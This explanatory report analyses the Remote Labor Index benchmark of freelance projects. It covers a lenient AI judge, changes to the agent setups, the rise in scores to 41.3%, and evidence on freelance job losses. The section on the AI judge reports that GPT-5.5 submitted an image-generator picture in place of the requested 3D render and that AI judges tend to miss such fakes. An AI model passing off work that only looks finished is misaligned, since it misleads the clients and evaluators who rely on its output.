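At 11.4 minutes per evaluation, human evaluators need between 91 and 137 hours to judge all 240 of a single agent's deliverables two or three times each, and better deliverables take longer to check. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opened the tested agent's and the professional's files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's version.

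The testers adjusted the judge on four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these models' work, and the testers set one threshold so that the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge, unchanged, on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
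| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The testers tuned the threshold to produce the match on the earlier models, so the match is not evidence that the judge is accurate. It could have accepted the right number of projects but picked the wrong ones. On the newer models, many of its verdicts must have been wrong. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15, so at least about 28 of its acceptances, or 65%, were wrong. By the same calculation, at least 25 of its 45 acceptances for Opus 4.8 were wrong. The overestimate remained when the testers tried other reasonable thresholds.

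GPT-5.5's picture of the apartment bathroom shows how such a mistake can happen. The client had asked for a render, which is an image that software computes from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator instead, and it looked attractive but didn't match the crude model. A judge that looks only at the picture sees good work. To notice the problem, it has to open the 3D project and examine the shapes, and operating 3D software is one of the things current agents do worst. So the AI judge tends to miss the same faults that the AI worker failed to fix.

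A rubric might not catch the fake either, because the fake would satisfy an item such as "includes a photorealistic view of the bathroom". Earlier models' failures were often easier to spot, which may be why a threshold that suited those models let through so much of the newer models' work.

Other evidence suggests that other AI judges share this weakness. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch's test. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. RAND, a US research organisation, lists bias and poor agreement with experts as problems with existing AI graders, particularly in specialised fields.

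Automatic grading does better when the questions are narrow. Scale Labs compared its automated checks of computer tasks with a separate judge, and the two agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. Each item is a specific requirement, whereas an RLI verdict covers the whole project.

The Center for AI Safety's judge was much better at ranking models than at scoring them. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.90, and it placed both newer models well above the earlier ones. This is a rough estimate because there were so few models, and the human scores of some of them differed by only a handful of projects. A developer could still use such a judge to check whether a new version had improved. But using its scores in place of the human ones would have tripled GPT-5.5's reported automation rate with no improvement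 in the deliverables.

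## How the agents were run, and how scores rose to 41% by November 2026

The agents tested in October 2025 worked under tight limits on time and software. The testers relaxed those limits while the models were also improving, so part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% comes from better test conditions. But the limits explain little of the gap with GDPval. GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model tested in October 2025, completed only 6.3% of the projects under the far more generous conditions of July 2026.

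### An hour and a few dollars per project

Some agents worked on a virtual desktop that Scale AI had built on Linux. They took screenshots, moved the mouse and typed, and could edit files and run commands. By default, a session ended after one hour. The agents that worked from a command line, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, used a scaffold called OpenHands. Mazeika and colleagues found that Google's version of Gemini 2.5 for operating computers struggled on the desktop because Google had tuned it for web browsers.

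Each agent could spend up to $30 per project, but the average cost was $2.34, or about $560 for one agent to attempt all 240 projects. A typical agent used less than a tenth of its budget before it either treated the work as finished or reached the one-hour time limit.

The prompt told every agent not to ask questions. It also told agents working on the command line to use OpenAI's generators for images and speech, and Google's Veo 3 for video, whenever a project needed them. Brand and Burnham point out that when a model is steered towards Veo, its work will have Veo's weaknesses, such as garbled lettering. That could ruin an advertisement with a brand name in it. Agents working on the desktop couldn't use Photoshop or the product design program Fusion 360, because neither runs on Linux, so they had to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

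Manus, the highest scorer, made most of its deliverables in June 2025, before OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had released the models it beat, and the rest in September. Using an older version of Manus probably didn't lower its score much, because Scale AI lists the later Manus 1.5 at 2.5% too.

GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line and two on the desktop. This difference is weak evidence for Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that models couldn't yet take full advantage of a desktop. If two equally good setups differed on only two projects, the same setup would complete both half the time. The Elo ratings of the two runs, 436.7 and 431.6, imply that the command-line version would win only about 51% of direct comparisons. The runs may also have differed in their access to media generators, which Mazeika and colleagues list only for the command line but Scale AI's leaderboard describes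 as available to all agents.

### Whether the limits held the models back

Brand and Burnham suspect that the setup made the models look less capable than they were (under-elicitation). They especially doubt the October 2025 round because of the one-hour limit and the lack of preinstalled software. They also think neither scaffold suited projects that require CAD files, layered images or 3D models.

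Claude Opus 4.5's result is the best evidence against a large effect. The benchmark's makers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. With these changes, Opus 4.5 completed nine projects, or 3.75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had completed five in the original setup, so the newer model and the better conditions together added only four.

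This makes it unlikely that time limits and missing software were the main obstacles in 2025. It doesn't rule out that the agents could have done better with a different setup, because extra hours help only if an agent can tell that its work isn't good enough and keeps going. The upgrades Brand and Burnham describe included nothing to make agents do that.

Brand and Burnham report that in GDPval's tests, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while Claude models ran through Anthropic's public website. This setup suits tasks that end in a document or spreadsheet, which a short program can produce. RLI's agents had at least as many tools, but for the earbuds project they also needed good 3D software and the ability to use it.

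Scores changed little until July 2026 and then rose quickly. The table lists the RLI scores published after October 2025, with the number of accepted projects each percentage implies.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| | GPT-5.2, default setting | 2.08% | 5 |
| | GPT-5.2, medium setting | 2.50% | 6 |
| | Manus 1.5 | 2.50% | 6 |
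| | Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, in Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

### A day, a graphics processor and a critic

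For the July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety replaced the custom scaffolds with ones that programmers use every day. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI. The center also added a tool that let the models operate graphical programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's desktop, or the product's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with a desktop |
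| Time limit | One hour by default on the desktop | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little preinstalled | More than 30 professional applications |
| Graphics processor | None listed | One Nvidia A100 where needed |
| Review before submission | By the agent itself | By a separate critic agent |

The applications included Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. The desktop still ran Linux, so the agents had GIMP and FreeCAD instead of Photoshop and Fusion 360. The graphics processor sped up jobs such as rendering, and the models ran at high reasoning settings.

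Fable 5 had a larger budget because its tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, cost more. The center set both limits high enough that few projects would hit them. If every project had hit its limit, a full run would have cost $12,000 for GPT-5.5 and $36,000 for Fable 5, compared with $143,991 for the human work. The automation rate doesn't include this cost. If prices follow the log-normal pattern, freelancers did about 40% of the projects for less than $150 each, so Fable 5 could count as having automated a project even if it cost more than the freelancer.

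The critic agent addresses the habit that probably left much of the 2025 budget unspent. After the worker agent produces a set of files, the critic opens them, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises the files, and the cycle repeats until the critic has no more objections or the budget runs out.

How much this helps depends on how good the critic is. Suppose a share *p* of first drafts are acceptable, the critic notices what is wrong with a bad draft with probability *d*, and the worker then fixes it with probability *f*. After one round:

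share acceptable = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *f*

With *p* at 5%, *d* at 50% and *f* at 20%, the share rises from 5% to 14.5%. If the critic detects only 10% of bad drafts, it rises to 6.9%. The formula doesn't account for good drafts that unnecessary revisions spoil.

The center found that the critic improved results, but its July report gives no score for agents run without it. The critic didn't stop GPT-5.5 from submitting the bathroom picture that didn't match its 3D model. Either the critic overlooked the mismatch or the worker failed to correct it within the budget. The center's AI judge was lenient, which suggests that an AI critic would also approve a lot of unfinished work.

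Newer models' work visibly improved even on projects they failed. When asked to change the diamond in a client's ring, Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, though it made crudely rounded prongs. In a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models produced smoother movement that better matched the voice-over. The center thought a client would still have rejected Fable 5's work on both projects.

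The July scores suggest that the 2025 setup explains only a small part of the gap between GPT-5's scores on RLI and GDPval. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on RLI, about 38 points below its GDPval score. GPT-5.5 scored about 6.3% on RLI in the July setup. If GPT-5 would have done no better in that setup, the change would have closed at most about an eighth of the gap. GPT-5.5's score is based on 15 successes, and its 95% interval extends to about 10%, but even a score of 10% would have closed only a little over a fifth of the gap.

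### Why Fable 5 has two July scores

Fable 5 scored 16.1% in early reports, including the newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That score covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished.

The suspension began on June 12, 2026 because of a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Bike4Mind's archive page for the model's safety documentation. 新智元 reported that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, so their absence probably did not bias the score much.

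Fable 5 scored 16.1% on 218 projects, which means it completed 35. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6% (35 of 240), which The Decoder gives as the worst case. At the same success rate, it would be expected to complete three or four of them. Anthropic later restored access, and the center revised the score to 15.8%, or 38 of 240. If the results for the original 218 projects didn't change, Fable 5 completed three of the other 22.

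Scale Labs did the human evaluation, according to the center. The Decoder attributes it to the center's own evaluators, but the center is the better source.

### The November 2026 scores

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The comparison table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives RLI scores for it and three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but none for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

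Anthropic doesn't say on the product page who ran the agents or judged their work, and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods. Each of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, as the table of scores shows. Four arbitrary percentages would all fit that well only about once in 300 cases, so the scores almost certainly cover the full benchmark.

Because 230 of the projects are private, the benchmark's makers must have either run the agents or supplied the projects. Scale Labs is the most likely judge, since it ran the human evaluations in July and the center directs developers to Scale AI for model evaluations. This is an inference, and who judged the work matters because Anthropic benefits from a high score.

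Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be due to chance. It completed 99 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 48%, far above the scores of the other three models. By contrast, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project. Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5 had in July, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fable 5.2 might have been able to score higher than 41.3%. Anthropic set its effort, which controls how much the model reasons, to "high", whereas the other three models ran at the highest effort available to them.

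Fable 5.2 was better than Fable 5.1 at some skills that RLI projects need. Its score rose from 44.8% to 73.4% on a test of reading charts, and from 83.5% to 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design and for making animations in code. Better vision should help an agent notice faults in its own drawings and 3D models, which the 2025 agents did badly. But vision can't fully explain Fable 5.2's RLI score, because GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as high on the chart test (71.0%) and only half as high on RLI.

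### Better models or a better setup

From October 2025 to July 2026, the best score rose by 13.3 points, from Manus's 2.5% to Fable 5's 15.8%. Comparing successive models from one developer gives a rough upper limit on how much of this rise came from the setup. Claude Opus 4.6 completed ten projects in Cowork, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the July setup. If Opus 4.8 was at least as good a model as Opus 4.6, the change in setup at most doubled the score. By the same reasoning, it multiplied the score of OpenAI's models by at most 2.5, because GPT-5.2 completed six projects in its better run and GPT-5.5 completed 15.

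The next table applies these limits to Fable 5.

| Assumed effect of the July setup | Fable 5's score without it | Part of the rise due to setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | None |
| Adds 4.2 points, as for Opus at most | 11.7% | 31% |
| Doubles the score, as for Opus at most | 7.9% | 59% |
| Multiplies it by 2.5, as for GPT at most | 6.3% | 71% |

The last three rows probably overstate the setup's effect, because they are calculated as if neither developer improved its model between versions. They could understate it if a stronger model makes better use of a critic and a day of working time. They are also based on small counts. Still, better models probably account for a substantial part of the rise, since even the lowest estimate for Fable 5 is more than twice Manus's score.

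The later rise, from 15.8% to 41.3%, seems to be due more to better models. If the testers kept the July setup, nearly all of the rise came from the models and a little from a lower price. Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so the same budget buys a quarter more tokens. A general improvement in the setup would have helped all four models, so it couldn't easily explain why Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, though a special setup for Fable 5.2 could.

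The line between model and setup is also becoming less clear. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, AI agents that each do part of a job. A model that can organise other agents to do and review the work depends less on the scaffold.

The makers could find out how much the 2025 setup held models back by running GPT-5 again on all 240 projects in the July 2026 setup. GPT-5 is a good choice because it already has a GDPval score and two RLI scores from October 2025. A second run without the critic would separate the critic's effect from that of the extra time, money and software.

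Explaining the later rise would also require a run of Fable 5.2 in the 2025 setup. The full rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 could then be split into two parts:

effect of the model = Fable 5.2 in the old setup − GPT-5 in the old setup

effect of the setup = Fable 5.2 in the new setup − Fable 5.2 in the old setup

The GPT-5 rerun would allow the same calculation in the opposite order, with the setup changed before the model. Any difference between the two results would show how much more a better setup helps a stronger model than a weaker one.

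The standard of judging could also have shifted, so the judges should see old and new deliverables mixed, without knowing when an agent made them. Brand and Burnham note that the makers haven't said how many judges they used after the original study.

The GPT-5 rerun would cost at most $12,000 in model fees at the $50 limit, and evaluation would take about 91 to 137 hours at the 2025 pace. The rerun could detect a fairly small effect. If GPT-5 kept its four successes and added six more, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

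## What an automation rate says about jobs

The share of paid work that people lose to AI can be much lower or much higher than the share of RLI projects that an agent completes. In the year to March 2026, Upwork freelancers in the work most exposed to AI lost about a tenth of their contracts relative to those in unexposed work, while the best agent at that time completed only 4.2% of RLI's projects.

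### From completed projects to lost jobs

RLI covers a narrow sample of work. It leaves out writing, which agents already did fairly well, and anything that requires contact with a client. Brand and Burnham note that remote labour includes far more than RLI does, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do every remote job.

Most jobs also include work that isn't a project. A staff designer discusses with colleagues which designs the company needs, learns its policies and revises drafts after feedback. Brand and Burnham point out that RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents all leave out this business context and back-and-forth. A freelancer's week is closer to what RLI tests, but freelancers also have to find clients, agree on prices and handle changes to the brief.

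Checking the agent's work also takes time. Suppose a designer works 40 hours a week, spends 24 of them on projects like RLI's, and always has an agent attempt each project first. If each project takes 11.5 hours, RLI's median, she does about two a week. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average to review a model's attempt, and at that rate she would spend 3.8 hours a week checking. The table shows how many hours she would save with an agent that completes 41.3% of projects.

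| Assumption | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes 41.3% of everything she does | 16.5 | 41% |
| It completes 41.3% of her project work only | 9.9 | 25% |
| She also has to check every project | 6.1 | 15% |
| She can also use parts of the failed attempts, which saves a third of her time on those projects | 10.8 | 27% |

A designer may be able to keep the good files from a failed attempt and repair the others, a benefit that the last row includes but RLI doesn't count. This is assistance, where a person finishes the project faster with the agent's help, rather than automation, where the agent does the whole project alone. At Manus's 2.5% automation rate, the designer would have saved 0.6 hours through automation and spent 3.8 hours on checking, so the agent would have been worth using only if its failed attempts were useful.

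Whether saved hours turn into lost jobs depends on the employer. Four such designers would together save about 43 hours a week, slightly more than one person's working week. Their employer could cut one job, or keep all four designers and complete about 80% more projects. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons an occupation can survive when AI does many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to be accountable, and lower costs may increase demand enough that employment grows.

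### Who delegates to the AI

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on these benchmarks to change jobs more than replace them. Workers would produce less by hand and spend more of their time planning, delegating to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents. They argue that a benchmark would need more complete tasks, set in the messy context of real work, to show that AI could replace whole jobs.

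Some evidence from 2025 and early 2026 supports the idea that people and AI work better together. In Upwork's own benchmark, as summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), agents alone completed simple tasks at limited rates. They improved significantly when people were involved, and improved further with several rounds of human input. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in this result. According to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork's data also showed that workers who used AI to assist them outnumbered those who used it for automation by more than two to one. That ratio predates RLI, and agents have improved a great deal since.

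The Center for AI Safety puts more weight on the trend. It presents RLI as a source of real data for the debate about automation, and cites the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months alongside reports of layoffs. On this view, a low score is an early measurement of automation that could soon affect many workers.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because the effect on jobs depends largely on who delegates the work. A company's staff designer may instruct the agent, check its work, and keep the job. On a freelance marketplace, the client can instruct and check the agent without hiring a freelancer. Delegation can also reduce staff jobs if one person can supervise work that used to take four. Brand and Burnham's argument is therefore a good reason not to read 41.3% as a share of jobs, but it is only weak evidence that employment won't fall.

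### The wage-loss dashboard

In July 2026, the center launched a dashboard that estimates how much AI-related layoffs cost each US state. Although the center promotes it together with RLI, the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) describes no calculation that turns an RLI score into lost wages. The dashboard starts from job cuts that employers attribute to AI. It combines them with the average salary of the affected workers and the wages they could lose, and expresses the result per person in each state. Those inputs suggest a calculation like this:

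wage loss per person = (job cuts attributed to AI × average salary) ÷ state population

In a state of ten million people, 5,000 job cuts at an average salary of $90,000 would come to $450 million, or $45 per person. The RLI score isn't part of the formula, so the result would be the same if the best agent still completed only 2.5% of projects. RLI's role is to support the claim that AI can do a growing amount of paid work.

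The center cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, which found that companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The center says the count includes only companies that name AI as the cause in regulatory filings, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

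The center acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, new jobs created by AI and productivity gains. These omissions could change the estimate greatly. A software engineer on $90,000 who finds an equally well-paid job after three months loses $22,500 in salary.

The dashboard probably leaves out freelancers as well, because a client who stops hiring them has no job cut to report. It may therefore miss losses in the market that supplied most of RLI's projects.

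### Fewer contracts in the most exposed work

The most detailed evidence on that market comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, by Siddiq and Zhang (2026) of the UCLA Anderson School of Management. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. To select the freelancers, they collected all 201,857 searchable profiles in March 2026 and kept those who had started at least one contract in 2022 and had listed a type of work.

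Each type of work received an AI exposure score, based on earlier research. The score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a person with a language model could do at the same quality in half the time or less. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. The score measures assistance, since a task counts even if a person still has to do half the work.

Siddiq and Zhang then compared how contracts changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in more and less exposed work. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected all types of work equally. In simplified form, their model for each freelancer and quarter is:

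log(1 + contracts) = *a* + *b* × exposure + *c* × after + *θ* × exposure × after

Here "after" is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 and 0 before, and exposure is rescaled so that translation, the most exposed work, scores 1. The estimate of *θ* was −0.0725, which means that contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. In the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026, the relative decline was 9.6%.

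The model has to add one to every contract count because freelancers had no contracts in 52.2% of the quarters, so the percentages are approximate. For someone who would otherwise have had two contracts, a 7% fall in "1 + contracts" is a fall from 2 to about 1.8, or roughly 10%.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied whether freelancers had become commoditized, meaning that clients had begun to treat them as interchangeable. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts a freelancer's contracts from the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. They calculated how much each of these four groups of information contributed to the prediction, averaged over every combination of the groups. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the contribution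 of hourly rate rose by about 1.1%.

Part of the first result is automatic, because the contributions add up to predicted demand and some of them must fall when demand does. The rise in price's contribution is more informative, but clients might have been using a high price as a sign of quality. Siddiq and Zhang tested this by comparing freelancers in the upper and lower halves of the price range. In the last four quarters, the gap in demand between them narrowed by 7.9% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, as contracts moved towards cheaper freelancers. The gap in demand between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 10.3% more. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the shift towards cheaper freelancers was smaller (3.2%) and not statistically significant.

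AI could therefore be reducing the value of a freelancer's experience even if it doesn't finish projects on its own. If a chatbot helps a beginner produce acceptable translations at a lower price, a client has less reason to pay for an expert. The expert loses the contract to another person, so an automation rate doesn't count the loss.

### Larger AI projects and fewer small contracts

Other figures show demand growing for some kinds of freelance work. *Work at the Frontier*, a report that OpenAI released with Upwork on November 10, 2026, found that clients were asking for different services and mixes of skills, and that AI-related projects had bigger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price AI-related postings had budgets about 52% higher than other postings of the same type and month. Posted hourly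 rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work logged about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

The comparison suggests that AI-related projects are larger rather than better paid per hour, although the fixed-price and hourly figures come from different contracts. It doesn't show that AI increased total demand for freelancers, because the analysis compares postings with one another and ends in April 2026. A market can lose many small jobs while the remaining AI-related ones have large budgets. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Upwork launched an app inside ChatGPT in April 2026.

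In Upwork's *UPWK 1Q 2026 Conference Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), chief executive Hayden Brown told investors that, from late February, faster adoption of AI had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less, and that "simple tasks are getting replaced with AI tools." Spending on AI-related work was growing at more than 40% a year and had passed an annual rate of $300 million, but Brown described AI's overall effect on the company as slightly negative.

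Upwork also estimated how much of its business AI could replace. It used a language model to classify the tasks within each job and found that tasks at high risk made up about 10% of client spending, down from 11% a year earlier. The company presented the decline as good news, but it also said the most exposed jobs were shrinking fastest. The share at risk could therefore be falling partly because AI has already replaced some of that work.

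The same problem affects averages. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that spending per active client rose 5% to a record $5,230 in the second quarter, while the number of active clients fell 4% to 763,000 and total spending fell 3.6%. If clients who bought only small jobs left, the average would rise without the remaining clients spending any more.

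### How demand can fall when agents rarely finish a project

RLI's median project cost $200, well below Upwork's $500 threshold. If RLI's prices follow the log-normal pattern, roughly 70% of its projects cost $500 or less. Many of these still require 3D models or animation that most clients couldn't produce with a chatbot. But some resemble the two Halloween advertisements, which Manus made with an image generator, as a client could have done.

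A client who does a small job with a chatbot doesn't need it to meet RLI's standard. The client knows what the result is for, can ask for changes, can fix mistakes by hand and may accept something plainer than a professional would deliver. The choice depends on a comparison like this one:

value lost through lower quality + cost of the client's time < freelancer's price + cost of hiring

Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a set of product descriptions, and the client spends an hour, worth $50, finding and briefing the freelancer. Hiring then costs $250. With a chatbot, the client spends two hours, worth $100, and gets a version worth $100 less to the business. That comes to $200, so the client uses the chatbot and never posts the job. An RLI evaluator comparing the two versions would probably fail the client's because it is worse than the freelancer's, even though the freelancer has lost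 the work.

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an earlier report in the same OpenAI series, found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. The share was 43.5% among messages about occupation-specific tasks. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a small-business owner who drafts copy, reviews a contract or does basic financial analysis independently. The study used more than 800,000 messages from US users, but it doesn't show how many of those users would otherwise have paid someone. Some would have done the task themselves or gone without.

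A low automation rate was compatible with a weaker freelance market. RLI measured whether an agent could complete a freelancer's whole project without help, but clients could stop hiring freelancers as soon as a chatbot made it easy enough to do the job themselves. For short pieces of text, that probably happened well before agents could produce a set of architectural drawings.

A higher automation rate may not reduce demand for freelancers. If an agent can produce most of an advertising video for a few dollars, a small business that never bought videos might pay a freelancer to plan and finish one. The effect on freelancers then depends on whether new projects add more work than automation removes from existing ones.

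### What the market data can't establish about cause

The decline in contracts is consistent with clients using chatbots instead of freelancers, but none of these sources contains direct evidence of that decision. Siddiq and Zhang have data on completed hires, not on job postings or proposals, and they can't tell why a particular client stopped hiring.

Their method assumes that, without AI, contracts in exposed and unexposed work would have followed the same trend. If something else after 2022 hurt translators more than photographers, it would look like an effect of AI. Two earlier studies of online freelance platforms, by Hui and colleagues and by Demirci and colleagues, also found that demand fell in exposed work after AI tools appeared. This makes a coincidence on one site less likely, although other changes in the economy could have affected several platforms.

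Because the study includes only people who were already working in 2022, it also can't measure total demand. If newcomers took more of the translation work, established translators would have lost contracts even if clients bought as many translations as before. The study also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, so it understates the decline if AI drove many of them out. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Siddiq and Zhang can't fully separate changes in how clients choose freelancers from changes in the kinds of jobs clients post.

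Upwork itself gives several causes for the lost contracts. Chief financial officer Erica Gessert said customers had blamed tariffs, rising energy prices and high interest rates, and that some of the smallest had turned to AI tools because money was tight. In those cases, both AI and the economy contributed, and there may be no single right way to divide the lost contracts between them. When Upwork cut its revenue forecast again after the second quarter, it assumed both faster AI automation and a labour market that didn't improve. PYMNTS also reports that fewer new clients were reaching the site because of changes to Google's search engine.

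Upwork postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation, according to figures from the data company Vollna cited in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million projects from 2025. Translation is the work most exposed to language models in Siddiq and Zhang's study, yet its postings fell less than those in IT, so exposure can't be the only cause. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. That fits the idea that AI replaces simple jobs first, but clients short of money might also cut small jobs before important ones.

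Researchers could get better evidence by following the same clients over time and checking whether those who start using a chatbot then post fewer small jobs than similar clients who don't. Clients choose when to adopt AI, often for reasons that also affect their budgets, so an experiment giving randomly chosen clients free access would be more convincing still. The experiment would also need to track what clients buy outside Upwork, since a client who leaves the site may have hired an employee or found a freelancer elsewhere.

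## How news reports set the result against claims of job replacement

Many news outlets cited the 2.5% result against predictions that AI would soon replace workers. It was good evidence that agents couldn't complete most of these freelance projects alone in October 2025. It was weaker evidence about office jobs, because RLI contains little ordinary office work. A single score also couldn't show how fast agents would improve.

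### Two headlines five weeks apart

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* covered GDPval on September 25, 2025. About five weeks later, ZDNET covered RLI. The news aggregator Briefly's summary of the ZDNET article, *The best AI agents are terrible freelancers*, gives the full headline, which ends with "for now". Someone who read only the headlines would have seen AI described first as overtaking people at work and then as terrible at it.

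The Axios headline overstated the results. Human experts won 52.4% of the comparisons outright against the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, so it hadn't displaced them. Axios also called GPT-5 "a close second", although it trailed Claude by about nine percentage points.

Axios reported that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. It explained that these figures count only the model's running time and fees, not the human work a real workplace would need. GPT-5's time saving shrinks to about 11% once an expert has to review each attempt and redo the bad ones. The article didn't mention that each request came with its full context, or that the models never had to deal with a client.

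Nobody in the Axios article predicted that AI would soon replace workers. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, expected people's tasks to change and thought the effect on the job market would be hard to track. He saw the economic value in AI "as a complement to workers". Axios instead set GDPval against doubts about whether companies were getting any return on their AI spending. An MIT study had recently found that most AI projects fail.

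ZDNET's article made the low score sound too general. According to Briefly's summary, agents could automate less than 3% of "the tasks required from the average independent contractor." RLI consists mostly of design, media and game projects and leaves out writing and client contact, so it doesn't measure the average contractor's work.

### Whose predictions the 2.5% was meant to answer

In the Futurism article *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actual Online Freelance Work*, Landymore called the results "damning" and compared them with OpenAI's claims. Chief executive Sam Altman had described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a "significant step along the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Landymore wrote that GPT-5, which completed 1.7% of the projects, was nowhere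 close to that.

That is a fair comparison with OpenAI's definition, since RLI tests paid work that an agent does alone. But it doesn't contradict Altman, who had called GPT-5 a step towards AGI rather than AGI itself.

Landymore also used the result against employers who were cutting staff in favour of AI. The 2.5% is weaker evidence here, because an employer can cut jobs without an agent that finishes whole projects if AI helps the remaining staff get more done. Landymore's other evidence included an MIT study in which 95% of companies that piloted AI saw no meaningful revenue growth. Axios had mentioned what was apparently the same study, but told readers that its methods were in dispute and presented GDPval as a better way to measure AI's value. Landymore left out the dispute and presented the study as further proof that AI doesn't work.

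Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Wired he hoped RLI would give "much more accurate impressions" of what AI can do. Landymore repeated this, along with Hendrycks's explanation that agents still have no long-term memory and can't learn skills on the job. Those flaws are serious obstacles to replacing an employee, but they probably explain few of the failures on RLI, because each project comes with its own brief and files, and an agent doesn't need to remember anything from the previous one.

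A week after the study came out, Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* contrasted the result with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Tech Brew, Amodei expected AI to eliminate half of white-collar jobs within a few years. His actual forecast, in an interview with Axios in May 2025, concerned only entry-level white-collar jobs, over one to five years.

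A test of what agents could do in October 2025 can't refute a forecast that reaches to 2030. At most, the low score showed how much agents would have to improve for the forecast to come true. Mantas Mazeika, the study's lead researcher, made roughly this point to Tech Brew, writing that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs but "things could look very different in five years." The best score reached 41.3% in just over a year.

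Tech Brew was less careful in its subheading, which suggested that "office automation" might be further off than the hype implied. But it acknowledged in the article that agents had mastered basic office tasks on other benchmarks. RLI has no projects in accounting, bookkeeping or financial planning, so it was poor evidence about office work.

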